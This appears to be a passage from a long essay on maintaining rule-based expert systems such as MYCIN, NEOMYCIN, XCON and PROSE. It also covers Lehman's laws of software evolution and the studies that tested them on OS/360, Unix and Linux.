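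He also gives examples of what a newcomer would face. Rule 500 divides the protein level in the spinal fluid into five ranges and assigns each type of meningitis a separate certainty in each range. The expert summarized this as low protein suggesting a virus and high protein suggesting bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. Someone who knew only these numbers would have little idea which ones they could safely change. Terms could also change meaning. MYCIN's "significance" of a culture came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination, as rule writers used it for whatever conclusion they wanted to influence. The program still performed correctly, but the rules that used the word became harder to read.

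### Keeping the strategy and the reasons

Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN's rule base as NEOMYCIN, which states the strategy separately from the medical knowledge. The medical knowledge includes an explicit classification of diseases, a network of causes, and rules that connect findings with diseases. The strategy consists of tasks, such as grouping the current hypotheses or refining one of them, and each task has meta-rules that do not name any disease. One meta-rule amounts to "if the current hypothesis has a more specific version that has not been pursued, pursue it".

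Screening works in the same way. NEOMYCIN stores the fact that alcoholics are a subtype of adults. To find out whether a patient is an alcoholic, it applies a general meta-rule that checks the broader class first. If the patient is a child, the program concludes that the patient is not an alcoholic and does not ask. The same meta-rule can prevent a question about neurosurgery when the patient has never had surgery. MYCIN handled such cases one by one, sometimes with an extra condition and sometimes with a separate rule.

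NEOMYCIN left some of its strategy implicit. Its meta-rules put other hypotheses at the same level ahead of more specific ones, but only the order of the meta-rules recorded this preference. NEOMYCIN also did little to record the reasons behind rules like the one about tetracycline. Clancey observed that none of the expert systems he reviewed represented the support for its rules.

William Swartout's XPLAIN system (1983) generated an advisory program from a description of the subject, so the reasons existed before the code did. He used it to rebuild the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of a heart drug. The older version could report that it lowered the dose when a patient's blood calcium was high, but it could not explain why. Swartout gave XPLAIN a model of the relevant facts, including that high calcium and digitalis can disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way. He also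 gave it general principles for acting on such facts. One was roughly that if a finding adds to a danger the drug already poses, the program should check for the finding and reduce the dose. An automatic programmer then broke the goal of administering the drug into smaller steps and recorded the fact and the principle behind each one. XPLAIN used that record to answer questions about the calcium step.

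Swartout continued this work with Robert Neches and Johanna Moore in the Explainable Expert Systems project. The approach is attractive for maintenance because a person changes the model and regenerates the program, so the reasons cannot drift away from the code as comments do. But somebody must first write a model and principles good enough to generate a program from, which is probably harder than writing the rules. The demonstrations were modest, covering parts of the digitalis program and an adviser on improving computer programs. The principles also have reasons behind them, which the system doesn't contain unless someone adds them.

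In 1993, Clancey reconsidered what such a reason could be. He still accepted the division into strategy, structure and support. He had originally treated support as objective documentation of why a rule is correct, but he now preferred to call it a design rationale, which records what was wrong with the previous version, given how people were using it. People can produce any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change. He had also come to think that the drift in words like "significance" was a normal part of changing a representation, and that no principled notation would prevent it.

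The version of the tetracycline rule that Clancey published in the 1980s applies to children under eight, but his 1993 notes give the age as seven. This may be a slip of memory. A maintainer who found both versions could not choose between them using the facts about bones and teeth, which explain only why there should be an age limit. The maintainer would need to know who set the limit and what went wrong with the alternative.

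Clancey also noticed a drawback of making strategy more explicit. NEOMYCIN had a meta-rule for asking a general question before a specific one. If this rule were replaced with the conditions that justify it, for instance that the physician is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare, the program would need data on the physician's time and the rarity of each finding. It would also stop applying the rule in other situations where it might have helped.

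### Comparing old and new versions

Bottaci's thesis examines whether systems like NEOMYCIN are really easier to change. His test is whether a change is an "extension", which an engineer can make from what the expert has already said, without asking for anything else. Adding a new road to his first route-finding program failed this test because the program stored whole routes as rules, so the engineer would have to ask which routes the road shortened.

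He applied the test to two pairs of medical systems: PUFF and CENTAUR, and MYCIN and NEOMYCIN. PUFF, a rule base that interprets lung function tests, was built with EMYCIN, which is MYCIN's rule engine and tools without its medical rules. Janice Aikins rebuilt PUFF as CENTAUR, which groups the rules under descriptions of typical cases of each disease and keeps the control steps in separate slots of those descriptions. The table lists the main changes he considered and whether each would be an extension.

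| Change | Original | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Add a sign that one particular lung disease is reversible | PUFF: yes | CENTAUR: yes |
| Add a sign that lung disease in general is reversible | PUFF: yes | CENTAUR: no, as it has no general category of lung disease |
| Consider the lung diseases in a different order | PUFF: yes | CENTAUR: yes |
| Use an early symptom to suggest which disease to consider first | PUFF: no | CENTAUR: yes |
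| Add that only adults are alcoholics | MYCIN: yes | NEOMYCIN: yes |
| Add a link between alcoholism and certain bacteria | MYCIN: no | NEOMYCIN: yes |
| Treat reliable and unreliable early symptoms differently | MYCIN: too different to compare | NEOMYCIN: yes; CENTAUR: no |

The effect of a rule depends on how the program organises its knowledge. Suppose an expert says that breathlessness on the stairs suggests obstructive airways disease. In CENTAUR, the engineer adds this to a list of trigger rules, which the program uses at the start to choose which diseases to pursue. PUFF would accept the same rule, but would treat it as evidence for confirming the disease and still test every disease in its fixed order. To make PUFF choose which diseases to pursue, the engineer would need a separate controlling rule for each possible selection of diseases in each possible order. The four diseases at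 the top level of PUFF's classification would require 64 such rules.

In MYCIN, a rule linking alcoholism to bacteria also needs conditions that specify its context. If its only condition were "the patient is an alcoholic", it would also apply when the meningitis was viral. The engineer has to find out which context the expert had in mind, then write the conditions in the order that produces the right strategy. NEOMYCIN needs only the plain link because its strategy supplies the context.

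The last change was hard to make in CENTAUR, even though CENTAUR has explicit control steps. In NEOMYCIN, an engineer replaces one meta-rule with two. In CENTAUR, the easiest method is to add a condition to each trigger rule that uses an unreliable symptom. The engineer must also place those rules after the others, or some of them will miss suggestions that the reliable symptoms would have made. If experts later changed their minds about a symptom, someone would have to check all the trigger rules again.

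Bottaci concluded from his small programs that organisation matters more than the rule format, and the case studies fit that conclusion. He still thinks notation matters, because engineers have to find and understand the organisation before they can change it. In CENTAUR they can find the order of diseases in a labelled slot, whereas in PUFF they must already know that the order of conditions in one particular rule controls it.

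This is good evidence against the strong modularity claim. If the rule format guaranteed that people could add knowledge in isolated pieces, a single clear counterexample like the breathlessness rule would be enough to refute it. The comparisons are much weaker evidence about how difficult maintenance usually is, because Bottaci worked through the changes by argument, apparently from published descriptions, and the two case studies include no maintainers, timings or error counts. His test can also be generous. It counts changing the order in which PUFF considers degrees of severity as an extension, because the expert supplies only one fact, even though the change may mean reordering many rules.

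The choice of systems and changes also favours the successors. Aikins and Clancey built CENTAUR and NEOMYCIN after studying the faults of the originals, partly to provide early suggestions. The two pairs are not independent, because both originals used the same rule language, and Bottaci sketches how the language of another expert system, PROSPECTOR, could express CENTAUR's strategy much more clearly. The pairs also don't compare rules with an alternative, since both successors still contain many rules. Bottaci's small programs test that more cleanly because they kept the organisation and changed only the notation, though on a toy scale. Finally, seven or so chosen changes can't show how often each kind arises. That would take a record of the changes people made to a large system while others depended on it.

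## XCON and the cost of constant change

XCON comes closest to providing such a record, because several of the people who built and maintained it published accounts of how it grew. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, began using the program in January 1980 to plan how the parts of each customer's order should fit together. Digital let its customers choose from a wide range of options, so most of the systems it sold were unique. Orders often lacked essential parts or combined parts that would not work together, and staff called technical editors had to find the faults and write assembly instructions. Digital had already tried and failed to automate this work with conventional programs when John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University started work on R1, as XCON was first called, in December 1978.

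### A thousand steps per order

At first, R1 handled only one computer, the VAX-11/780. A typical order had about 90 components. A database listed properties such as voltage and number of ports for each of the 420 components Digital then supported, and the rules covered how to combine them. R1 produced a set of diagrams for the technician who assembled the machine.

*R1* (McDermott, 1980), a technical report, describes some of the constraints. Circuit boards plug into backplanes, which are rows of slots, and a box holds five four-slot backplanes. A nine-slot backplane can usually replace two four-slot ones, but not the second and third, because the box has one voltage regulator for the first two backplanes and another for the rest, and all the boards in a backplane must draw power from the same regulator. Some boards also need panel space in the cabinet. If there isn't enough, R1 may have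 to install the boards in a different order or add a cabinet. A rule about one board therefore depends on how other rules have already configured the backplanes, boxes, cables and cabinets.

The report counts 480 configuration rules. Of these, 96 start a subtask and 384 extend a partly finished configuration, but all have the same if-then form. A rule's name does not always show which kind it is. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) gives an English version of a rule called PUT-UB-MODULE-6. It has eight conditions, including that R1 is placing boards in backplanes and that the next board is a multiplexer with no panel space yet. Its only action is to start the subtask of checking panel space, although its name suggests that it puts a board somewhere.

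McDermott had expected R1 to propose a placement and then test it, so each group of rules in the prototype included one that checked whether the subtask was complete. These checks turned out to be unnecessary because R1 had enough information at almost every step to make a placement it would not have to undo, and a subtask was over when none of its rules matched any more. The exception was ordering the boards on the unibus, a connection for peripheral devices, where R1 sometimes had to try several sequences.

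Someone tracing a run therefore meets few dead ends, but the run is long. In a test on 50 orders, R1 fired an average of 1,056 rules per order. *R1*, a shorter conference paper McDermott published the same year, also reports how the rules were connected. On average, three different rules could fire immediately before any given rule, and three immediately after it. Leaving out the rules that only produced output, there were 666 rules and so about 2,000 possible steps from one rule to another, less than half a percent of the 443,556 there would be if any rule could follow any other. This is some evidence that rules in a real system interact far less than a count of pairs would allow. But the measure covers only rules that fire one after the other, so it leaves out longer-range links, such as when an early choice of cabinet determines whether a board fits hundreds of steps later.

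### Why the rule base kept growing

McDermott's papers give the size of the rule base up to the end of 1980. The later figures come from *R1 And Beyond* (winter 1985), the edited text of a 1983 talk by Polit, a Digital researcher, and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen.

| Date | Rules | State of the program | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype that configured simple orders | McDermott |
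| September 1979 | about 750 | Ready for formal testing | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 772 | First version, written in OPS4 | McDermott |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Rewritten version, in OPS5 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New capabilities and corrections added | McDermott |
| About 1981 | about 1,000 | Digital's own group takes over maintenance | Polit |
| 1983 to 1985 | 2,500 | Handles all VAX-11 systems made in the United States | Polit |
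| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital is writing a successor | Soloway and colleagues |

The two figures for June 1980 are for different versions. The larger figure also includes 292 rules that contain no specific knowledge of computers but that R1 needed in order to use the other 480.

The early growth came from correcting mistakes. In the spring of 1979, McDermott guessed that R1 had about half the knowledge it needed. He showed its configurations to experts, and a fault they found usually led to several new rules, because discussing it reminded them of related cases. By September the rule base had tripled. R1 had needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

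Late in 1979, six experts checked R1's work on 50 orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and recommended that Digital start using it. Digital expected that R1 would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly. But between May and December 1980, the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: errors in the component database, wrong rules, missing rules, order-entry errors, and complaints about configurations that were correct. On those figures, R1's rules were at fault in roughly 16% of orders. In about 8%, the people supervising R1 objected to a correct configuration, so even specialists could not always tell whether its output was right.

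Other rules came from unforeseen requests. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that R1 added the missing parts to incomplete orders, although this was one of the main reasons for building it. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and the plants preferred to assemble what they could while someone asked the customer about the rest. The team made R1 configure such orders a second time, leaving out the parts that depended on missing ones. This took about 50 rules and less than a month of one person's work. About 100 more rules allowed R1 to follow special guidelines for customers who ordered many nearly identical systems. Another 100 or so planned the layout of cabinets on the customer's floor, and problem reports led to 100 more.

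McDermott saw this as support for the claim that rule-based programs can grow a little at a time. Nobody had planned for the second pass or the customer guidelines, and both required virtually no change to the existing rules. But the guidelines made those rules harder to understand. The new rules recognise when a guideline applies, change the facts in working memory so that R1 will satisfy it, and let the original rules carry on. Anyone who wants to predict what the original rules will do must also know about a hundred others that may change their facts first. The number of rules a team has to edit is therefore a reasonable measure of how easy an addition is to make, but a poor guide to how easy the result is to understand.

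McDermott had already seen the rule base become harder to follow. In the first half of 1980, his group rewrote R1 in OPS5, which let them write more readable conditions. A literal translation would have taken a few weeks, but they spent about four person-months because they also wanted to remove accumulated duplication. They removed about 100 rules that only tested whether a goal was complete, 50 that fetched data, and another 150 by generalising and simplifying. They added about 50 rules, half of them for new capabilities. The other half replaced ordinary program code for two subtasks. The team had used code there because the experts swore, wrongly, that they had supplied all the relevant knowledge.

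The new version could do more with two-thirds as many rules. McDermott concluded that programs of this kind have to grow bit by bit, because experts remember what they know only when they see the program's mistakes, but that knowledge added this way tends to become "convoluted" and harder for the program's maintainers to understand. He expected R1 to need more than one rewrite. His technical report of April 1980, more than a year before he published this conclusion, had described such systems as easy to refine and extend. Both remarks could be true if each addition is easy to make but the accumulated additions are hard to understand.

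### Half the rules in a year

By 1987, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, according to Soloway and colleagues. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or twelve every working day, though the count may include added and deleted rules as well as edited ones. Digital itself estimated that 40 to 50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, according to *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993), which describes a later system at AT&T.

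XCON kept changing largely because Digital kept releasing new options and extended the program to more of its computers, including the PDP-11 family, which had more than ten times as many components as the early VAX. XCON was little help in selling a product it did not yet cover, so the maintainers could not put changes off until they had time to tidy the rules.

Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital planned for a group of 12 people to take over R1, with five maintaining and developing the rules. McDermott says they needed about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5, after which they could make suitable changes. Polit reports that the group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over maintenance. They probably spent the three months learning the language and much of the remaining time learning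 the program. Digital later set up a training programme to avoid repeating the problem. It combined a fourteen-week course with a nine-month apprenticeship, about a year in total.

This would have made staff turnover a bigger problem. If training still took a year in 1987, about half the rules a newcomer studied at the start would have changed by the end. Some of the people who knew R1 best had also stopped working on it. Dick Caruso, the Digital engineer who had explained to McDermott how the task broke down into subtasks, moved to another job within the first year, and in 1981 Carnegie Mellon handed further development to Digital.

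According to Wright and colleagues, no one person could keep up with all the product knowledge, so the R1 project divided the rules into modules and let maintainers specialise. Each person then has less to learn, but a specialist in one module may not notice that a change affects rules in another. The separate rule files in the Hubble system had the same problem.

Another major difficulty, according to Yen and colleagues, is that large rule bases usually do not specify each rule's role. R1 had rules that placed a part, started a subtask, fetched data or checked whether a goal was complete, and the if-then format did not distinguish them. A maintainer who wants to change a rule has to work out which of these jobs it does, and it may do more than one.

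Suppose someone deletes PUT-UB-MODULE-6 because it doesn't place anything. R1 relied heavily on choosing specific rules over general ones, so if a more general rule for placing boards also matched, R1 would have chosen PUT-UB-MODULE-6. With that rule gone, the general rule acts and may put the multiplexer in a cabinet without enough panel space, though anyone checking the general rule would find nothing wrong with it.

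### The rewrite in RIME

McDermott was still working on these problems in 1986, when he published *The Taming of R1* with van de Brug and Bachant. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor to XCON called XCON-in-RIME. Yen and colleagues, who were not part of the project, say Digital created the language because maintaining XCON was "a nightmare". RIME was meant to make explicit the steps and roles that maintainers previously had to infer.

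An XCON rule that the University of Auckland reproduces in English suggests what this involves. The rule, originally written in a language developed from OPS5, helps to decide whether a disk can go into a cabinet. Its first condition names the current step, mounting options in containers, much as each Hubble rule began by checking which goal was active. R1's rules already began with such a condition in 1980, so the steps were partly explicit from the start. But naming the step does not show whether the rule proposes something, carries it out or moves on to another step.

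Stating a rule's role should make the rule easier to read and help a maintainer find the other rules that do the same job. It would not reduce the number of product changes. It also would not stop two correctly labelled rules from interfering with each other, unless the language also limited what rules with each role could do.

Soloway and two colleagues assessed XCON-in-RIME's "potential" to be easier to maintain than XCON while Digital was still writing the new version. Their assessment was a forecast, because nobody had yet maintained the finished program through a year of product changes. One of the three, Judith Bachant, also had a stake in the outcome, since she had written about R1 with McDermott and published a chapter on RIME in 1988. A stronger test would have given the same product changes to maintainers of both versions and compared their times and errors.

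Their account of the old system, which did not depend on a forecast, was that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming more and more difficult to change. Both could be true because customers and plants judged XCON by its configurations, while maintainers had to change its rules. Whenever a configuration was wrong, somebody could report it and a maintainer could fix the rules. As the rules became harder to understand, each fix presumably took more work, but the configurations could remain just as good as long as Digital paid for that work. A manager who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed that the rules were getting harder to change.

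It is harder to tell how much of the difficulty came from the rules themselves, because XCON's size, the range of products, the rate of change and the number of people involved all increased together. Conventional programs also tend to become more complex as people change them, as the computer scientist Meir Lehman had argued, so XCON alone cannot show that a program of the same size would have been easier to maintain if it had not been written as rules.

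### Success and what it cost

XCON was nevertheless a commercial success. Middlesex University's lecture notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, report that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy and was thought to be saving Digital $25 million a year. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the other accounts. Polit called XCON an integral part of Digital's manufacturing and far superior to the version delivered in 1980.

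XCON's success is good evidence against the view that rules were a mistake. Digital's conventional programs had failed, whereas XCON took less than a person-year to become good enough for regular use. Savings of $25 million a year would pay for a lot of maintainers. But a company can profit from a program that nobody fully understands, and success made XCON harder to understand, since each improvement led the plants to ask for more and Digital to extend it to more machines. Even at 98% accuracy, somebody had to catch the 2% of orders it got wrong. McDermott worried in 1981 that Digital's managers had not accepted that XCON would always make mistakes. He thought they saw it as a program that somebody could finish, when they should have seen it as an expert.

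According to the Middlesex notes, XCON also needed expensive rewriting to restore its operation. Meanwhile, Digital kept investing in such systems. It built XSEL, which helped sales staff choose components and passed the order to XCON. XCON's maintainers had no time to maintain XSEL, so Digital had to train a separate group to do it. In *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital* (1989), Barker and O'Connor looked back on a decade of building a core of configuration systems. Dennis O'Connor had been R1's main sponsor at Digital since 1979.

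### Describing the product instead

In 1981, John Ulrich and Kalman Reti at Digital were trying out a version of R1's knowledge that used frames, or structured descriptions of objects. AT&T built a configurator on similar lines for its telephone equipment, and it processed its first order in August 1990. Its developers, Wright and colleagues, thought the most serious drawback of R1's approach was the effort of keeping its rules current and consistent. This mattered at AT&T because some of its products changed almost as fast as Digital's.

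Their system, PROSE, keeps its product knowledge in C-Classic, a language for describing kinds of objects and the limits on their properties. One kind of equipment shelf, for example, can handle up to 224 DS1 lines, a standard type of digital connection. It has seven slots for two kinds of circuit pack, those that serve the lines and those that monitor them. Two rules relate these numbers:

- The number of line packs is at most 7 minus the number of monitoring packs.
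- The number of line packs is the number of lines divided by 28, minus the number of common packs (bundles of power and interface circuits).

Suppose a customer wants 224 lines and two monitoring packs on a shelf with one common pack. The second rule requires 224/28 − 1 = 7 line packs, but the first allows at most 5. C-Classic detects the contradiction, and PROSE reports it and lets the user decide which request to change.

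These rules avoid the problem of the second cabinet. When C-Classic recognises an object as a shelf of this kind, it applies every rule for such shelves that has the data it needs, so it does not have to choose among them. Each rule only adds a limit, so no rule can remove a fact that another needs, and the two limits conflict whichever is applied first. Digital's rules described steps in building a configuration, and each step changed the situation for the next. AT&T's rules describe what makes a configuration valid, so PROSE can also check configurations that customers have worked out themselves.

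C-Classic also checks the descriptions against each other when it loads them, and often finds inconsistencies before anyone runs the program. Developers can attach a sentence to each rule, and the one for the first rule explains that line packs and monitoring packs share seven slots. MYCIN's rules left out this kind of reason. However, developers can still change a rule in C-Classic without updating its sentence.

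Wright and colleagues report that AT&T made sweeping changes to its first PROSE product soon after release, and that they handled these by editing only the product knowledge. The sales, engineering and customer service staff who used the system could use the new version immediately. Product experts could also understand the descriptions with a little help. These are the developers' own judgements, and they list most of the business benefits as expectations.

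The approach also moved some of the difficulty elsewhere. For the first product, only 15% of PROSE's code was product knowledge, and the rest was mostly conventional programming. That included the search for the cheapest layouts, which tried configurations with one equipment frame, then two, and so on. C-Classic could not express "either this or that" or "not this", so the developers wrote a few test functions by hand. Product experts could read the descriptions but did not yet edit them, and the developers were still planning tools to let them do so.

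PROSE had been in use for about three years when Wright and colleagues described it, and they called it a moderately sized system. After about the same time in use, XCON had perhaps 2,500 rules, and Digital was still pleased with how its maintenance was going.

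## Growing complexity in long-maintained software

The problem XCON's maintainers had may be peculiar to rules, or it may affect anyone who maintains a program that customers use for years. Meir Lehman began studying the general problem inside IBM in 1969, hoping to make the company's programmers more effective. IBM kept his study confidential and changed nothing as a result, according to *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013), a review of the four decades of research that followed.

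### Programs with a fixed specification and programs without one

Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, classified programs by how they relate to their surroundings. An S-type program ("S" for specified) only has to satisfy a formal specification, so it is finished once it is correct. One example is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. An E-type program ("E" for evolutionary) carries out a human activity or deals with part of the real world, and people judge it by whether its results still suit them. Lehman also defined a class in between, for problems that people can state exactly but solve only approximately, though he later paid it little attention.

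The parcel rules could belong to either type. A program that only has to apply those three rules never needs to change, but one that has to make sure parcels travel safely needs a new rule when the shop starts selling power banks. XCON was clearly E-type, because Digital kept changing its products.

MYCIN was also E-type, although bacteria change more slowly than computers. *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (Lehman and Ramil, 2001) explains that programmers build assumptions into their code, usually without recording them, and that outside events can make those assumptions false. A rule that links *Coccidioides* to travel depends on the organism staying in the San Joaquin Valley. The unusual winds carried the organism elsewhere, which made the rule unreliable even though nobody had changed it.

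### Lehman's eight laws

Lehman published three laws of software evolution in 1974 and had extended them to eight by 1996. The later versions apply only to E-type programs. Three of the eight matter most for how easily people can understand a program.

The law of continuing change holds that people must keep adapting a program or it becomes steadily less satisfactory. Software doesn't wear out, but the equipment and business around it change, and using a program gives people new ideas about what it could do. For example, the plant managers asked Digital for a second configuration of incomplete orders.

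The law of increasing complexity holds that a program becomes more complex and harder to change as people modify it, unless they work specifically to prevent this. Belady and Lehman, in *The Characteristics of Large Systems*, explain how sensible decisions lead to this result. Editing a few lines is nearly always quicker and cheaper than redesigning a subsystem, so for any one change the maintainer is right to edit. But each change is fitted into a structure designed for other purposes, and over an endless series of changes that structure decays. The exception for preventive work makes the law hard to refute, because the maintainers of a program that stays simple may have worked to keep it so.

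The law of conservation of familiarity concerns a program's developers and users, who must relearn how it behaves after each release. Lehman observed that releases with unusually many changes tended to be followed by releases with few, and by 1996 he had concluded that the need to stay familiar with a program limits how fast it can grow. On this view, maintainers no longer know their own program once it changes faster than some rate. XCON's maintainers may well have passed that rate if half of its rules changed every year.

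The other five laws are easier to state:

- Continuing growth: people must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied.
- Declining quality: a program's quality appears to fall unless its maintainers adapt it rigorously to its surroundings.
- Self-regulation: measures such as size jump about from release to release but follow smooth trends over the long run.
- Conservation of organisational stability: an organisation's rate of work on a program stays roughly constant over the program's life, or over long phases of it.
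- Feedback system: developers, managers and users affect one another through many loops, so no single group controls how the program develops.

These overlap, as Lehman and Ramil acknowledge. Critics also complained that Lehman had defined his terms imprecisely, that he had started from one unusual program, and that "law" was the wrong word for something managers direct. Lehman answered that the laws describe organisational and social forces that programmers cannot control, much as shopkeepers cannot control supply and demand.

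### OS/360, release by release

Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, studied OS/360, IBM's operating system for its mainframe computers. For each release, they had data on its date, its size in modules, the number of modules added, deleted or changed, and the labour, machine time and cost. They excluded the first release and another that was a side development, which left 21 data points.

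They had no good measure of complexity, so they used the share of the system's modules that programmers handled in preparing a release. If a program is well organised, a change should stay in a few places. The share rose over time, and the curve they fitted was 0.14 + 0.0012R², where R is the release's sequence number. The system grew by about 200 modules a release, from a starting value of 760. The rate of work stayed at about eleven modules a day, despite better tools, more use of high-level languages and changes in staffing.

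Putting the three fitted trends together gives a rough idea of what an average release involved:

| Release | Modules in the system | Share handled | Modules handled | Days at eleven a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,760 | 17% | about 300 | about 27 |
| 10 | 2,760 | 26% | about 720 | about 65 |
| 15 | 3,760 | 41% | about 1,540 | about 140 |
| 20 | 4,760 | 62% | about 2,950 | about 270 |

Each row adds the same 200 modules, but adding them takes ten times as long at release 20 as at release 5. Although the real releases overlapped and varied a good deal around these averages, the intervals between them lengthened in roughly this way. Belady and Lehman's earliest successful forecasts relied on this lengthening.

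Three OS/360 releases grew by more than about 400 modules, and all three went badly. IBM had to follow one with an unplanned clean-up release, and the other two ran late and performed disappointingly. After the last of them, IBM split the operating system into at least two systems. The limit of about 400 modules had hardly changed in almost ten years. This is probably the best support in the OS/360 data for conservation of familiarity, though three bad releases are a small sample.

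Belady and Lehman also found that when programmers worked faster, they handled a larger share of the modules in the same release. The researchers inferred that hurried teams were fixing the symptoms of faults but not the causes, and people who had worked on the system agreed.

The share of modules handled is a crude measure, as Belady and Lehman admit. A module counts as handled whether someone rewrote it or changed one line, and some requests, such as support for a new kind of processor, might touch most modules of even a tidy system. The rising share could therefore reflect more ambitious requests as well as a worse structure. The evidence is somewhat stronger because a smaller IBM operating system showed similar trends, as did programs from an organisation outside IBM, although the outside data were preliminary.

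### The exponential formula

Belady and Lehman begin their explanation of the growing work with faults. Each time a team repairs a program, it removes some faults, leaves others, and introduces new ones. The next round of repairs removes some of the old and new faults, leaves the rest, and adds more. Some faults then come from the original design, some from a repair, and some from a repair of a repair. The number of possible histories doubles each round and reaches 64 by the seventh, even if the total number of faults never rises. A maintainer who wants to fix a fault without causing another needs to know something of its history.

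They therefore supposed that the difficulty of making changes grows as a power of 2, with an exponent that rises as the program ages. Documentation, easy access to it, and learning by the team all reduce the exponent. The difficulty stays level if these keep pace with the program's complexity, and doubles each time they fall another unit behind.

Textbooks give a slightly different version, M = P + Ke^(c−d), as stated in GeeksforGeeks' *Belady’s and Lehmann’s Model in Software Engineering*. M is the total maintenance effort, P is the productive part, such as design, coding and testing, and K is a constant. c is the complexity that comes from poor structure and documentation, and d is how well the maintainers know the program. If P is 100 days and K is 10, the total is 110 days when c and d are equal. It rises to about 174 days when c exceeds d by 2, and to about 646 when c exceeds d by 4,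 with about 546 of those days spent finding out how the program works.

The formula is useful for thinking about XCON because it shows two ways maintenance can get harder. The rules can become more tangled, which raises c. Or d can fall, even if the rules are no worse, because the people who know them leave or because the rules change faster than anyone can relearn them. But c and d have no agreed units, and Belady and Lehman called their own version qualitative. The trend they did measure, the share of modules handled, fitted a quadratic curve about as well as an exponential one. The claim that effort rises exponentially therefore rests more on plausible reasoning than on measurement.

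In another of Belady and Lehman's models, managers divide a fixed budget between progressive work, which users notice, and what the model calls antiregressive work, such as documentation and restructuring. If they neglect antiregressive work, they have to spend more later on coping with complexity. Suppose each unit of progressive work needs a quarter of a unit of antiregressive work. With a budget of 100, managers can spend 80 on progressive work and 20 on antiregressive work indefinitely. If they spend all 100 on new features this year, they find after a few years that 40 goes on coping with complexity and only 60 is left. In Belady and Lehman's simulations, managers neglected antiregressive work until progress visibly slowed, caught up for a while, and then neglected it again. Complexity still rose over the long run. R1's rewrite in 1980 was antiregressive work, and it helped, but the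 number of rules then went straight back up.

### Testing the laws on other software

Pirzada carried out the first thorough test in a 1988 doctoral thesis on the Unix operating system. Commercial versions of Unix behaved as Lehman expected, with growth slowing as they aged. The research versions at Bell Labs grew rapidly, and the academic ones from Berkeley grew faster and faster. Pirzada thought commercial pressure caused the decay. That would fit XCON, whose maintainers could rarely postpone a change.

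Lehman's later project collected data from several companies, including the software firm Logica and the computer maker ICL. Lehman and Ramil report that six of the eight laws were broadly consistent with the data, among them increasing complexity and conservation of familiarity. Herraiz and colleagues, citing an earlier paper from the project, say the project had too little data to confirm increasing complexity, so the data may have fit that law only loosely.

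Open-source software later gave researchers access to complete code and change records. In 2000, Godfrey and Tu found that Linux, the open-source operating system kernel, was growing at an accelerating pace, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a program gets steadily harder to extend. Lehman called Linux an anomaly and objected that Godfrey and Tu had counted lines of code, whereas he counted modules. Bauer and Pizka, Robles and colleagues, Koch, Israeli and Feitelson, Vasa, and Neamtiu and colleagues published later studies. The results below are taken from the summary by Herraiz and colleagues.

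| Study | Software | What they measured | Increasing complexity | Conservation of familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godfrey and Tu, 2000 | Linux | Growth in size | Did not hold | Did not hold |
| Bauer and Pizka, 2003 | 8 projects | Qualitative review of process and architecture | Held | Held |
| Robles and colleagues, 2005 | 19 projects | Growth in size | Did not hold | Did not hold |
| Koch, 2005 and 2007 | 8,621 projects | Growth in lines of code | Failed in part | No result |
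| Israeli and Feitelson, 2010 | Linux | Size, branch counts, a maintainability index | Did not hold | Held between minor releases only |
| Vasa, 2010 | 40 systems | Size and several complexity metrics | Did not hold | Held |
| Neamtiu and colleagues, 2013 | 9 projects, 705 releases | Size and density of defects | Did not hold | No result |

All seven confirmed continuing change and continuing growth. Herraiz and colleagues conclude that those two laws remain valid, but that the law of increasing complexity does not hold for open-source software. They consider most of the other laws unsettled.

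Koch's sample is weaker evidence than it looks, because about two-thirds of his projects had a single developer and many projects on the site he used were abandoned. An abandoned project seems to fit the law because it has stopped growing. About 40% of his projects grew at an accelerating rate, and these were usually the large ones with many participants.

Israeli and Feitelson found that Linux's growth accelerated only up to release 2.5 and was linear afterwards, and that the earlier curve consisted of several straight segments. The shift to linear growth coincided with a new release policy, under which developers stopped keeping separate stable and unstable branches. Israeli and Feitelson concluded that Linux fits most of Lehman's laws, but that its average complexity was falling and its quality improving.

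The six studies that concluded that complexity was not increasing used counts, although only maintainers can report that a program has become harder to understand. Three of them relied on growth alone, reasoning that a program whose growth is accelerating cannot be getting harder to extend. But growth can also accelerate because more people join the project or copy in code from elsewhere, even if each change is harder than the last.

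### What the counts leave out

The falling complexity reported for Linux is an average across functions. Israeli and Feitelson used cyclomatic complexity, which for a simple function is the number of decisions in it plus one. If a program has ten functions that each score 10, and programmers add thirty that each score 2, the average falls from 10 to 4. The original ten are still as hard to read, and there are thirty more functions to know about. This is roughly what happened in Linux, where programmers kept adding small functions. The maintainability index, which they used to measure quality, also combines averages of size and branching, so it can improve for the same reason.

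Splitting a function has a similar effect. If a programmer divides one function with nine decisions into three with three decisions each, the score drops from 10 to 4 per function, whether or not the code becomes easier to follow. The split may well help if each part does something a reader can name. If not, the reader must follow the same nine decisions while jumping between three places.

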